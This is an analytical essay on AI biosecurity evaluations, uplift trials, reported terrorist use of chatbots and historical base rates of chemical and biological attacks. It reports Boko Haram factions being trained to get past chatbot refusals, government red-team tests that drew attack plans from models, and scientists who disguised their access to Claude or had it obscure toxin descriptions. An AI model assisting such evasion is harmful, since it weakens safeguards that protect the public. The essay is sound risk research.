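# What the absence of AI-enabled mass-casualty attacks shows about tests of dangerous AI capability

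## What is being inferred from the absence of attacks?

Companies that build large AI models test whether the models can help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and government institutes in the United States and Britain run similar tests. Their concern is a *mass-casualty attack*, a deliberate attack that kills or injures many people. The only direct way to measure this danger is to count attacks, so testers measure something related, such as how well a model answers questions about virology. A test result used to stand in for the danger is a *hazard proxy*. A *risk claim* is a conclusion someone draws from that result about how likely real attacks are or how much harm they would do.

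Scores on tests used as proxies for AI hazard have risen steeply since 2024. Yet as of December 2026, there is no publicly known chemical, biological or comparable mass-casualty attack that would have failed, or been much smaller, without help from AI. One reading is that the tests measure the wrong thing. Another is that such attacks were always so rare that a few years without one mean very little. Choosing between these readings depends on what the tests measure and what people said would follow from a high score.

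### What the tests measure

The cheapest tests are multiple-choice quizzes. LAB-Bench, from 2024, has questions on research papers, figures, laboratory protocols and molecular biology. *LABBench2* (2026), which introduces a harder successor with more than 1,900 tasks, reports that models came close to the ceiling or passed human performance on several parts of LAB-Bench. LAB-Bench tests usefulness to biologists, and its score becomes a proxy for danger only when a safety team treats it as one. Safety teams rely heavily on quizzes. The research group Epoch AI found in June 2025 that automatically graded questions made up around 40% of Anthropic's tests for biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Quizzes are a weak test because a model that has absorbed every textbook will do well on textbook questions. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a piece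 of journalism from February 2026, gives the counterexample of a theatre student who has all the textbooks but still can't measure out 50 microlitres of liquid without contaminating it.

Troubleshooting exams test the practical knowledge that textbooks leave out. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic preparedness, introduced in spring 2025. It has 279 questions about laboratory methods and what to do when they go wrong, 172 of them with images, and test-takers must pick every true statement from a list. Experts answered questions in their own specialities. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each and could use any resource except colleagues and language models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from November 2026, reports that they scored 21.1% on the text-only questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In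 Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of the expert virologists.

Anthropic's Claude followed, going from below the expert baseline to comfortably above it within a year, and Beam's developers say their model is among the highest scorers. They also note that the exam leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so a high score shows practical virology knowledge but not the ability to carry a weapons project from start to finish.

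Quizzes and exams test the model without a beginner using it, but much of the worry is about beginners. *Uplift* is how much more a person can do with AI than with other tools, such as web search. The most demanding way to measure it is to put people in a laboratory, and the nonprofit Active Site ran such a trial in the summer of 2025. METR (2026), an evaluator of AI models whose researcher Luca Righetti was a senior author of the trial, says the o3 result motivated it. The model could beat virologists on a written test, but it was unclear whether a novice could put that ability to use.

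*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. 76 of them could use the internet, and the other 77 could use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Before being assigned to a group, everyone had safety training and four hours of training on how to use language models. They then had a stocked laboratory and a list of goals, but no further instruction. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, they worked alone on five tasks that together model building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

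The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, 68.8% against 55.3%, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In a pooled analysis devised afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI raised the success rate on a typical task about 1.4-fold. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with anything from some hindrance to a good deal of help. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

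The trial can't show that AI doesn't help novices. So few people finished in either group that, by the researchers' own calculation, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Outside forecasters also overestimated the completion rates, though by less. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts beforehand, and the forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it. These forecasters knew how well the models scored on exams, and they expected AI to more than double the success rate. That is decent evidence that exam scores had led them to expect too much success in the laboratory, at least with those models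 and users.

Researchers still dispute why the models failed to help. One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that nobody writes down. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that the models had given a lot of wrong advice. In the DNA task, the first analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as asking for the right materials. Only 29 of them used the right pieces with the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. That puts the success rate at the hands-on stage at up to 41%, compared with about 21% under the original count, though Rodriguez and colleagues concede that some of the others might have failed at the bench anyway. They add that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and that a new trial could find more uplift.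 Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and call inexperience in the laboratory a weak safeguard. Both pieces come from SecureBio, which built the VCT and so has some stake in the answer. Even so, the recount corrects the first analysis and makes the 2025 result a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

Models of the same generation helped novices a great deal with computer-based problems. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices up to 13 hours on sets of biology problems, including the VCT and LAB-Bench, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The 4.16 and 1.4 figures aren't directly comparable, because one measures accuracy on questions and the other measures completion of physical tasks. The direction of the difference agrees with the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), which interprets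 the literature as showing larger gains in digital analysis than in lab work. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models alone often outscored the novices using them. Novices evidently don't get the full benefit of what a model can do, and a test of the model alone will miss that shortfall.

Newer tests are no longer about beginners. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes OpenAI's latest set, in which the model predicts the outcomes of unpublished experiments, invents methods in computational biology and carries out a simulated laboratory workflow on its own. These tests come closer to measuring what a capable model adds to a capable scientist's work, but they are still proxies for it.

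### From a score to a risk claim

A high score can lead to casualties only if several other conditions are also met. The table lists these conditions in order and shows what the tests measure about each.

| Link | What has to be true | What the tests observe |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model can give correct and useful help | Quizzes and exams measure this directly, on their own questions |
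| Access | An attacker can get that help from the model as the public meets it | Little: the Active Site trial ran with safety filters off. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite safeguards |
| Intent | Somebody wants to attack, and wants to do it this way | Nothing: the participants are volunteers or paid staff |
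| Execution | That person obtains materials and a workplace, does the work and isn't caught | A part: laboratory trials observe bench skills, with the materials and the laboratory supplied |
| Harm | The weapon works and hurts many people | Nothing |

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, express much the same chain as a product. For each route to an attack, expected harm per year is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. The harm added by AI is this product with AI minus the product without it. They then scale the result according to how the developer releases the model, since a model that anyone can download is open to more misuse than one behind a company's filters.

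A test score bears mainly on P. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is one serious attempt a year and that AI raises its chance of success from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. The risk is ten times higher, but the average wait for a successful attack is still a hundred years. A hazard proxy could therefore track P accurately, and the risk claim could be right, without anyone alive today seeing such an attack. If N instead stays close to zero, even a large rise in P adds almost nothing to expected harm, so there can be very little danger even when the score is frightening.

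Anterola and colleagues tried to estimate these quantities for biology and found too little evidence to support a numerical threshold. People often move from a test score to a conclusion about risk more quickly than that. *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, an essay from soon after the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, argues from Anthropic's precautions and the VCT results to the dangers of models that anyone can download. That may be sensible as a precaution, but the steps in the argument about intent and execution rest on the essayist's judgement, not on the test.

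### How the developers' own assessments changed

In 2024 the published evidence gave little reason for alarm. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed four early studies of whether language models help people plan a biological attack. The most worrying conclusion came from an exercise with about a dozen students and no comparison group. The RAND Corporation (45 participants) and OpenAI (100) compared AI with the internet alone, and neither found a statistically significant difference. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without full statistics. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models of the day posed no immediate risk, and that access to information is only an early stage in a long process that also requires materials, training and a laboratory. Those models all predate o3, so the conclusion about immediate risk is out of date, but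 an attack still requires much more than information.

This changed in 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education to develop such weapons. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives the reasons. In one trial, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and experts graded the plans written with Claude much higher than those from an internet-only group. An eight-person laboratory pilot in 2024 had shown no uplift, though all the participants, with or without AI, did surprisingly well at some fairly basic procedures. Anthropic described written planning trials as imperfect proxies. Epoch AI, an outside group that reviewed the published tests, thought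 the stricter protections were largely justified.

Transformer reports that by December 2025 OpenAI was describing GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices to cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 Anthropic kept the same protections on Claude Opus 4.6 and admitted it was unsure how uplift on an evaluation translates into uplift in the world. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* placed older models, including Opus 4, "well below the threshold" at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Anthropic declined to give the same assurance for current models, and therefore restricted a wide range of biological queries on its newest ones. The assessment of Opus 4 doesn't contradict the 2025 decision, which was about novices.

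At each of these steps, a developer can no longer rule out a danger, but that is different from estimating how large the danger is. This difference tends to get lost in public discussion. Quiroz (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, reported in June that the heads of the three companies had warned Congress that AI is making bioweapons too easy to design and create. Anthropic was more careful in its September report, writing that evaluations are evidence of what a model can do but "cannot concretely demonstrate" that anybody would ever use that ability to make a biological weapon. Anthropic, which perhaps interprets its own scores more cautiously than any other company, is saying in effect that the tests cover only the first link or two.

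### Two inferences from the same silence

Sceptics infer from the absence of attacks that the test scores must be tracking something other than danger. Models have outscored virologists since early 2025, and ordinary people can use them, so the sceptics argue that attacks would have followed by now if the scores tracked danger.

Abi Olvera comes close to this argument in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, but bases it on the long record of rare attacks rather than the quiet since 2025. The biosecurity practitioners interviewed for the piece say attacks are rare partly because biological weapons are hard to make and partly because they are bad weapons. An attacker can't time or aim a virus. People who want to do harm mostly choose bombs or guns, and AI makes those attacks easier to plan too, so it hardly changes how the weapons compare. Olvera complains that AI researchers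 study how the weapon is built, while practitioners look at whatever limits it most. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University makes the related point in Transformer that having the skills doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use them this way.

If Olvera is right about motive, hardly anyone was trying to carry out an attack, so we would expect to have seen none whether the tests measure capability well or badly. Her argument is a good one against alarming risk claims, but it gives no reason to think that the VCT mismeasures what a model knows about virology. The sceptical inference depends on distinguishing bad tests from sound tests of a capability that isn't the bottleneck, because the two problems call for quite different remedies. The evidence that exams overstate practical help comes from the laboratory trial, and it would exist even if there had been an attack.

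Others never expected an attack by now. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, by Righetti, analyses one scenario, in which individuals or very small groups engineer a virus to start an epidemic. It assumes that technical barriers currently make this very unlikely, and proposes capability tests that would show those barriers weakening. In 2025 Anthropic placed the whole subject among "low-probability/high-impact scenarios". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that AI leaders almost unanimously named an engineered pathogen as their greatest fear, but it described the threat as plausible but not likely. In an essay quoted by Transformer, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that there may be many malicious but otherwise average people, and that if they get an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". Anyone who held any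 of these views should have expected no attack in 2025 or 2026.

In July 2023, Fox News reported that Amodei saw a "substantial risk" that within two to three years AI systems would be able to fill in all the missing pieces for a large-scale biological attack. That period ended in July 2026. His forecast was about what AI systems would be able to do, so it should be checked first against evaluations of those systems. A count of attacks is only indirect evidence, because other things must also happen before an AI system's ability leads to an attack.

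The inference also depends on which attacks count. An attack is *AI-enabled* if it would have failed, or been much smaller, without AI. It is *AI-assisted* if the attacker merely used AI along the way. For example, an attack is AI-assisted if the attacker asked a chatbot for something a search engine would have turned up in five minutes. People planning violence have certainly consulted chatbots, but this shows only that attackers use the tools available to them, not that AI made the difference, as a risk claim about uplift requires. The distinction can also weaken the sceptic's case, because deciding whether an attack would have failed without AI means judging something that didn't happen, and an AI-enabled attack could be mistaken for an AI-assisted one.

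The absence of attacks is evidence against a claim only to the extent that the claim implied there would have been attacks by now. Three quiet years on a fault are almost no evidence against a forecast of one great earthquake every two centuries or so, but they would refute a forecast of a damaging tremor every month. Similarly, if someone believed in early 2025 that a novice with a chatbot could already start a pandemic, and that many such novices were eager to, the absence of attacks counts against that view much more than it would against an estimate that the chance of an attack was one in a hundred per year.

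Most of the public warnings fall somewhere between those two, and it is hard to say where, because phrases like "sooner or later" and "low-probability" give no yearly rate. No period without attacks could count against such a warning, but it is also very little help in deciding how worried to be this year.

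## What has happened so far, and what has not?

People have used chatbots while preparing attacks, and some of those attacks killed people. The claim that nothing has happened since models began to outscore virologists is therefore false, and sceptics have to start from a narrower one. How narrow it must be depends on what the AI did in each known case.

An AI-assisted attack is AI-enabled if AI was necessary to it. Otherwise, AI was either helpful, meaning it saved the attacker time or improved the result, or incidental, meaning little would have changed without it. To tell these apart, an investigator would want to know what the attacker asked, what the model answered, what the attacker did with the answer and what a search engine would have found. The public usually learns only what the attacker asked.

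### Attackers who consulted a chatbot

By July 2026, there had been deadly attacks and foiled plots involving AI in the United States, Canada, Israel and Finland, according to *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026). In the best-known early case, on 1 January 2025, a serving Special Forces soldier shot himself in a truck that then exploded outside a Las Vegas hotel, slightly injuring seven people. The Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reported that he had used ChatGPT for guidance on explosives and tactics. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given him publicly available information, along with warnings. A soldier with his training had little need of that guidance, so AI looks incidental here, or at most a convenience.

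The man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 killed himself and injured four people. US investigators said he had asked an AI chat program about explosives, and prosecutors accused a second man of supplying him with chemicals. Court records in such cases tend to include only the user's side of the conversation. Black Eagle Group's *Intelligence Brief // THREAT-INTEL-2026-004* (2026), an unsigned private brief and a weak source, reports that the public documents in three American explosives cases from the first half of 2025 give the users' queries but omit the AI's responses. Those documents therefore don't show whether the AI refused, gave confident nonsense, or gave sound instructions.

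In Pirkkala, Finland, also in May 2025, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls. The Irish Examiner reports that he allegedly produced his plan and manifesto with a chatbot. *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11*, an Associated Press report (Cook, 2026), describes how he allegedly shared the manifesto in WhatsApp groups and recorded the attack on Snapchat. The chatbot may well have made the writing easier, but a knife attack doesn't require a language model.

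Some lists of AI-related terrorism include cases that hardly belong there. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) covers a report by the monitoring group MEMRI, which names three incidents from 2025. One is the truck attack in New Orleans on New Year's Day, which killed 14 people. According to Broekaert and Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, the attacker used smart glasses to scout the French Quarter and a peer-to-peer service to rent an electric truck. An ordinary phone camera would have done much the same job as the glasses, so counting those 14 deaths as AI-assisted terrorism stretches the term a long way.

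The Delhi bombing of November 2025, in which a car exploded near the Red Fort and killed more than a dozen people, is harder to dismiss. McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports that Tech Against Terrorism, which monitors extremists' use of technology, found that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand. But *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a charge sheet that India's National Investigation Agency filed in May 2026, according to which the main accused reportedly used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a rocket device. That is a different weapon from a car bomb, which weakens the connection. What he learned may have contributed to the explosion anyway, or it may have belonged to a plan that was never carried out. It is also hard to argue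 that an attacker who had YouTube depended on ChatGPT, since even the Active Site novices who had AI found YouTube more helpful.

In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI disclosed afterwards that it had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the previous June over violent content. The ban raises a serious question about when a company should call the police, but it isn't evidence that ChatGPT gave any practical help with the attack.

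### How many plots involve chatbots?

Single cases can't show how common this is. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), by researchers at the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), collects violent plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 in which generative AI played an operational part, excluding its use for propaganda. It counts "at least eleven" plots but then refers to analysing twelve, and its introduction doesn't explain the difference. The total is about a dozen in 22 months.

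For comparison, Cook reports 45 terrorist attacks in the European Union in 2025 alone, about half of which failed or were foiled. They killed six people, and Cook says none was a major mass-casualty incident, but doesn't say how many casualties that would take. This count differs from the count of chatbot plots in region, period and definition. It comes from Europol, the EU police agency, which keeps no statistics on "nihilistic" violence, the category in which EU officials place the Finnish stabbing. Even so, the known chatbot plots look like a small minority of all plots.

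ICCT describes its dozen plots as supported by chatbots, which means the plotters used chatbots but may not have needed them. In its opening example, police in Montreal arrested a teenager in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, before any attack took place. The police allege that the teenager used AI in the suspected planning, but they have released few details.

Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, draw on their own database of cases from that year. Plotters used AI to learn about subjects ranging from secrecy to explosives, to generate images of the attack they had in mind, and to get step-by-step advice in conversation. Broekaert and Webber report a notable rise in such cases during 2025. Some rise was inevitable however useful AI was to plotters, because they adopt popular software as everyone else does. Broekaert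 and Webber point out that before chatbots, plotters relied on forums, social media and messaging apps. CSIS expects AI to make lower-level attackers modestly more competent rather than to cause a wave of sophisticated attacks, and the cases so far fit that.

In some cases, the chatbot is only where a threat is discovered. In October 2026, Australian police arrested a Sydney man who had allegedly told Claude that he was going to shoot children at a nearby childcare centre. *Man arrested after allegedly discussing Sydney childcare mass shooting plans* (Singh, 2026) reports that Interpol had flagged the conversation. The man's lawyer called it a stress-induced outburst that followed an attempt to get help from the chatbot with an ear infection. Singh reports no attack and nothing to suggest that Claude helped the man prepare one, but a count of all cases involving a chatbot would still include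 this one.

News stories often cover tests of chatbots alongside real plots, which makes the two easy to confuse. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable attack plans for its investigators, as Juelich (2026) recounts in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*. Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models and found that around a third of the responses gave a would-be attacker usable help. These results are hazard proxies for bombings and shootings, as the virology exams are for pandemics, and do not add to the count of attacks.

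### Boko Haram's AI units

The best evidence that AI has helped people to kill probably comes from north-east Nigeria, where two rival factions of the jihadist group Boko Haram are fighting an insurgency. One, Islamic State West Africa Province, is aligned with Islamic State. In July 2026 Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published a study of both factions, for which she held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* gives a full account of the study.

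They described an organised effort. Between 2023 and 2025, foreign operatives came to the Islamic State faction's camps and trained selected commanders to use the major chatbots and get past refusals. About 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. The rival faction got its training through other jihadist contacts. Both factions set up dedicated AI teams, which ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* puts at between five and 20 people. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools, so they sent questions up the chain of command and received answers the same way.

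The questions were about captured equipment, broken weapons, explosive devices, tactics and what had gone wrong in the last operation. One former member credited AI with bigger explosions. Another recalled an attack in which the group sent 200 fighters and lost 60, and said they had learned from AI that sending only 20 sometimes makes sense. Some of the ideas were bad. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* recounts how the Islamic State faction used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that its fighters could clear defensive trenches. Eighteen died in training, and eight made the jump.

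Juelich didn't measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities and, according to HSToday, doesn't claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) likewise interprets the study as showing a gain in planning and troubleshooting, and perhaps no more than that today. But ASIS International quotes a line from the study that comes close to saying that AI did make such attacks possible. According to that line, several improvements together "enabled complex operations, such as coordinated multi-site drone attacks", which no single improvement would have allowed.

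Former members can describe in interviews what changed after the AI teams appeared, but their accounts can't show whether AI caused the changes, because there was no similar group without chatbots to compare with. Juelich thinks AI know-how reached Boko Haram by the same routes that had long carried weapons skills and drone knowledge, so the group may have been getting better at several things at once. It had also been extremely lethal without AI. ASIS International puts the deaths in the conflict since the early 2000s at about 43,000.

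People who have left an armed group may also misremember, or exaggerate for an interviewer, and nobody has independently measured the explosions. But members of two rival factions told broadly similar stories, which makes it hard to believe that they invented the AI teams. On this evidence, AI helped Boko Haram, and some of that help probably led to deaths.

The study is less informative about current models than its date suggests. Juelich did the interviews in summer 2025 and early 2026, but ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees, including mid-level commanders and technical specialists, were last involved with the groups in 2024. Most of the AI use they described therefore predates o3 and the jump in virology scores. Models have become much more capable since then, and AI companies say their safeguards have improved too.

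The interviews yielded very little on chemical and biological weapons. Some former members said that the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons, but Juelich writes, in a passage that The Decoder quotes, that its use of AI "remains conventional". Considering such weapons falls far short of trying to make them, and nothing in the remark connects it to AI. Still, the group has staff, subscriptions, outside trainers and practice at getting around refusals, and at least some of its members were open to such weapons. Yet the uses of AI that former members described to Juelich were for bombs, guns, drones and raids.

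### Five biology cases from Anthropic

None of the plots above involved biology. The most detailed public evidence of worrying real-world use of AI in biology comes from five case studies in Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026. As far as Anthropic knows, no private company had published evidence of this kind before. The people involved are all working scientists. Anthropic withholds their names, institutions and countries, and does not claim that they intended harm. The cases drew its attention because they combined sensitive research with efforts to disguise who was using Claude, or from where.

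The first case began in May 2026, when an automatic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project was to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. The researchers appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. Claude later helped edit documents from the same research, and Anthropic infers from them that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

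Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu viruses adapt to mammals. Anthropic thinks the research group probably had such viruses in its laboratory. Anthropic's filters had confined the work to two of the company's weakest models, and it judges that their help was limited and mainly clerical. In the third case, a user had a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5, draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes smallpox. The drafting took about an hour, and the application covered everything from the central hypothesis to the statistics. The filters allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

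The remaining two cases concern venoms and toxins. One researcher built an atlas of venom components and a system for designing new ones. The explicit goal was to develop painkillers and antidepressants, but the same system could have produced paralysing agents. The other researcher redesigned toxins on a computer for a national research programme, and told Claude to describe some of them vaguely in progress reports.

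None of these is an attack, a failed attack or a known plot. One or more may belong to a state weapons programme. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet programme whose thousands of researchers mostly believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Or all five may be what they appear to be, and the researchers may be secretive mostly because they want a product that isn't sold in their countries. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concludes that such institutions persistently use Claude for research that could serve civilian or weapons purposes, but says explicitly that it does not take the cases as evidence of an imminent biological threat.

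AI helped with these projects, but nothing suggests that it was necessary. A well-drafted application saves time for someone who already has a laboratory, funding and years of training, but it probably gives them no new ability. A strong model might make more difference in the toxin design work, but Anthropic gives no estimate of uplift there. Anthropic also selected the evidence from its own records, and outsiders can't check it. The evidence supports a policy Anthropic favours, which is to vet users before giving them access to the strongest biological capabilities. Still, I would not expect a company to invent cases of people getting round its own controls.

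These scientists are far more experienced than the novices in the Active Site trial, so the five cases provide little evidence about whether a beginner can turn a chatbot's advice into a virus.

### Which statement of the silence is true?

The table sorts the cases by weapon, harm and the role of AI. The judgements in the last column are based on public information, and a full set of chat logs could change several of them.

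| Case | Weapon | Harm | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans, January 2025 | Vehicle | 14 killed | Incidental: smart glasses for scouting |
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Explosives | Attacker dead, seven slightly injured | Probably incidental |
| Palm Springs, May 2025 | Explosives | Attacker dead, four injured | Unclear: the AI's answers aren't public |
| Pirkkala, May 2025 | Knife | Three injured | Incidental to the injuries |
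| Delhi, November 2025 | Explosives | More than a dozen killed | Possibly helpful: the reported research was on a different device |
| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | Guns | Eight killed | No practical help established |
| Boko Haram, mostly 2024 | Explosives, guns, drones | Deaths, but no count of those due to AI | Helpful, by former members' accounts |
| Anthropic's five cases, 2026 | None: biological research | None known | Helpful, from clerical work to drafting and design |

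Terrorists have used AI, and AI-assisted attacks have killed people, although the evidence for those killings is thinner than the headlines suggest. In Las Vegas and Palm Springs only the attackers died, and the three girls in Pirkkala survived. Among the cases here, the evidence that AI-assisted attacks have killed anyone other than the attackers comes mainly from Boko Haram, and from Delhi if the cell's research counts as assistance. If it does, there has also been an AI-assisted mass-casualty attack, since the Delhi explosion killed more than a dozen people, which is mass-casualty by any ordinary definition.

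Nobody is in a position to know whether an attack of any kind has depended on AI. AI may have been necessary, and not just helpful, for one of Boko Haram's bombs or drone attacks, but interviews with former members are not precise enough to show this.

Up to December 2026, no publicly known mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons depended on AI. This statement doesn't cover bombs, guns, cyberattacks or war, or any attack that investigators have missed or kept to themselves. Anthropic's report describes a small freelance team that used Claude to build software for armed drones able to pick out human targets, with a strike point in Ukraine as the demonstration. That is alarming, but it isn't a counterexample.

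People have still tried to use such weapons. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, cites a count of more than 40 plots and incidents involving the poison ricin since the late 1970s. None of these caused mass casualties, although GNET does not say how many casualties would qualify. It also discusses a plot that the authorities in the Indian state of Gujarat disrupted.

A list of cases can't prove that no AI-enabled mass-casualty attack has happened, but the people best placed to find one haven't reported any. Juelich wants governments to take seriously the risk that terrorists will seek AI's help with chemical and biological weapons, but the cases she found involved bombs and raids. Anthropic searched its own records for biological misuse and found scientists writing grant applications and designing toxins, but no resulting attacks.

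## How rare were such attacks before AI could help?

The *base rate* is the number of attacks of a given kind per year before AI could help. We need it to judge how surprising it is that the last two years passed without an AI-enabled mass-casualty attack. Researchers' counts of biological attacks range from four a year to none in half a century, mostly because they differ in what they include.

### Counting the attacks

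The Global Terrorism Database records attacks since 1970 by groups and individuals outside government, including failed attempts but not plots that never reached an attempt. *Bioterrorism* (Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone, 2022) counts 33 biological attacks in the database between 1970 and 2019, with nine deaths and 806 injuries. That is 0.66 attacks a year, or 0.02% of all recorded terrorist attacks. There were probably fewer attackers than attacks, because one suspected perpetrator accounts for many of the American cases. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral* counts 38 biological attacks in the same database over the same years.

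Databases that include plots give much higher numbers. *Going Viral* draws mainly on POICN, a collection of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents from 1990 onwards that includes plots and attempts to acquire an agent as well as attacks. When last updated, in 2017, it listed 107 biological incidents. The Combating Terrorism Center article counts only 11 since 2012, all small, and identifies no successful mass-casualty attack by terrorists with a contagious agent.

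Tin, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons*, used a similar database for 1990 to 2020. An event qualifies if somebody not under a state's direct control intentionally used, planned or threatened violence, including violence against property. Purely criminal acts with no ideological motive don't qualify. There were 123 biological events, about four a year, and 434 chemical events, about 14 a year. The rule is broad enough to include 26 chemical events involving butyric acid, which is known mostly for its smell, and four biological events involving sewage.

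The biological events on this longer list injured 59 people, compared with 806 on the shorter one. The Rajneeshee cult's poisoning of restaurant diners in Oregon in 1984, which made 751 people ill, accounts for the difference. The longer list leaves it out because it starts in 1990.

Chemical attacks are more common and deadlier. Tin and colleagues count 965 deaths and 7,540 injuries from them. *Five Decades of Global Chemical Terror Attacks* finds 383 chemical attacks in the Global Terrorism Database between 1970 and 2017, and *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* finds 353 in the same database after removing duplicates. Both counts average out to seven or eight attacks a year. But attacks peaked at 32 in 2016, when Islamic State was making chemical weapons in Iraq and Syria, and had fallen to between three and five a year by 2020 and 2021. The long-run average is therefore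 too high an estimate of how many attacks to expect in the years since chatbots became available.

Few of these cases come anywhere near a mass-casualty attack. The table shows how quickly the biological rate falls as the threshold rises.

| What counts as a case | Cases | Years | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any plot, threat or attack | 123 | 1990–2020 | 4.0 |
| An attack carried out or attempted | 33 | 1970–2019 | 0.66 |
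| A terrorist attack that killed anyone | 1 | 1972–2014 | 0.02 |
| At least 100 people killed or injured | 1 | 1970–2019 | 0.02 |
| At least 100 people killed | 0 | 1970–2019 | None seen |

The third row comes from a 2015 risk analysis summarised in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017). The analysis lists 42 bioterrorism incidents, and only the anthrax letters of 2001 killed anyone. The other databases record a few more deaths, so its count of one fatal incident is low. The case in the fourth row is the Rajneeshee poisoning, which killed nobody. All the other attacks in the Global Terrorism Database together injured about 55 people, so none of them can have injured 100.

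Large chemical attacks are less rare. *Chemical Warfare Through the Ages* describes a 2009 gas attack that injured more than 200 students at an Afghan girls' school, and three al-Qaeda chlorine bombings in 2007 that killed 23 people and injured 380 in total, so at least one of the bombings killed or injured more than 100. Including the Tokyo subway attack of 1995, at least three chemical attacks killed or injured more than 100 people in the 31 years to 2020, or about one a decade. A full search would probably find more.

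Researchers have to extrapolate to estimate the rate of attacks bigger than any on record. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use a power law in which each tenfold rise in deaths makes an attack about three times rarer. They start from one biological attack a year, which implies that an attack kills more than 100 people once every ten years. Fifty years of records should then contain about five such attacks, but they contain none. The starting rate is probably too high, because the formula assumes one attack a year that kills somebody, and the list they summarise has only one in 43 years. They call the method naive and offer the result only as a rough guess.

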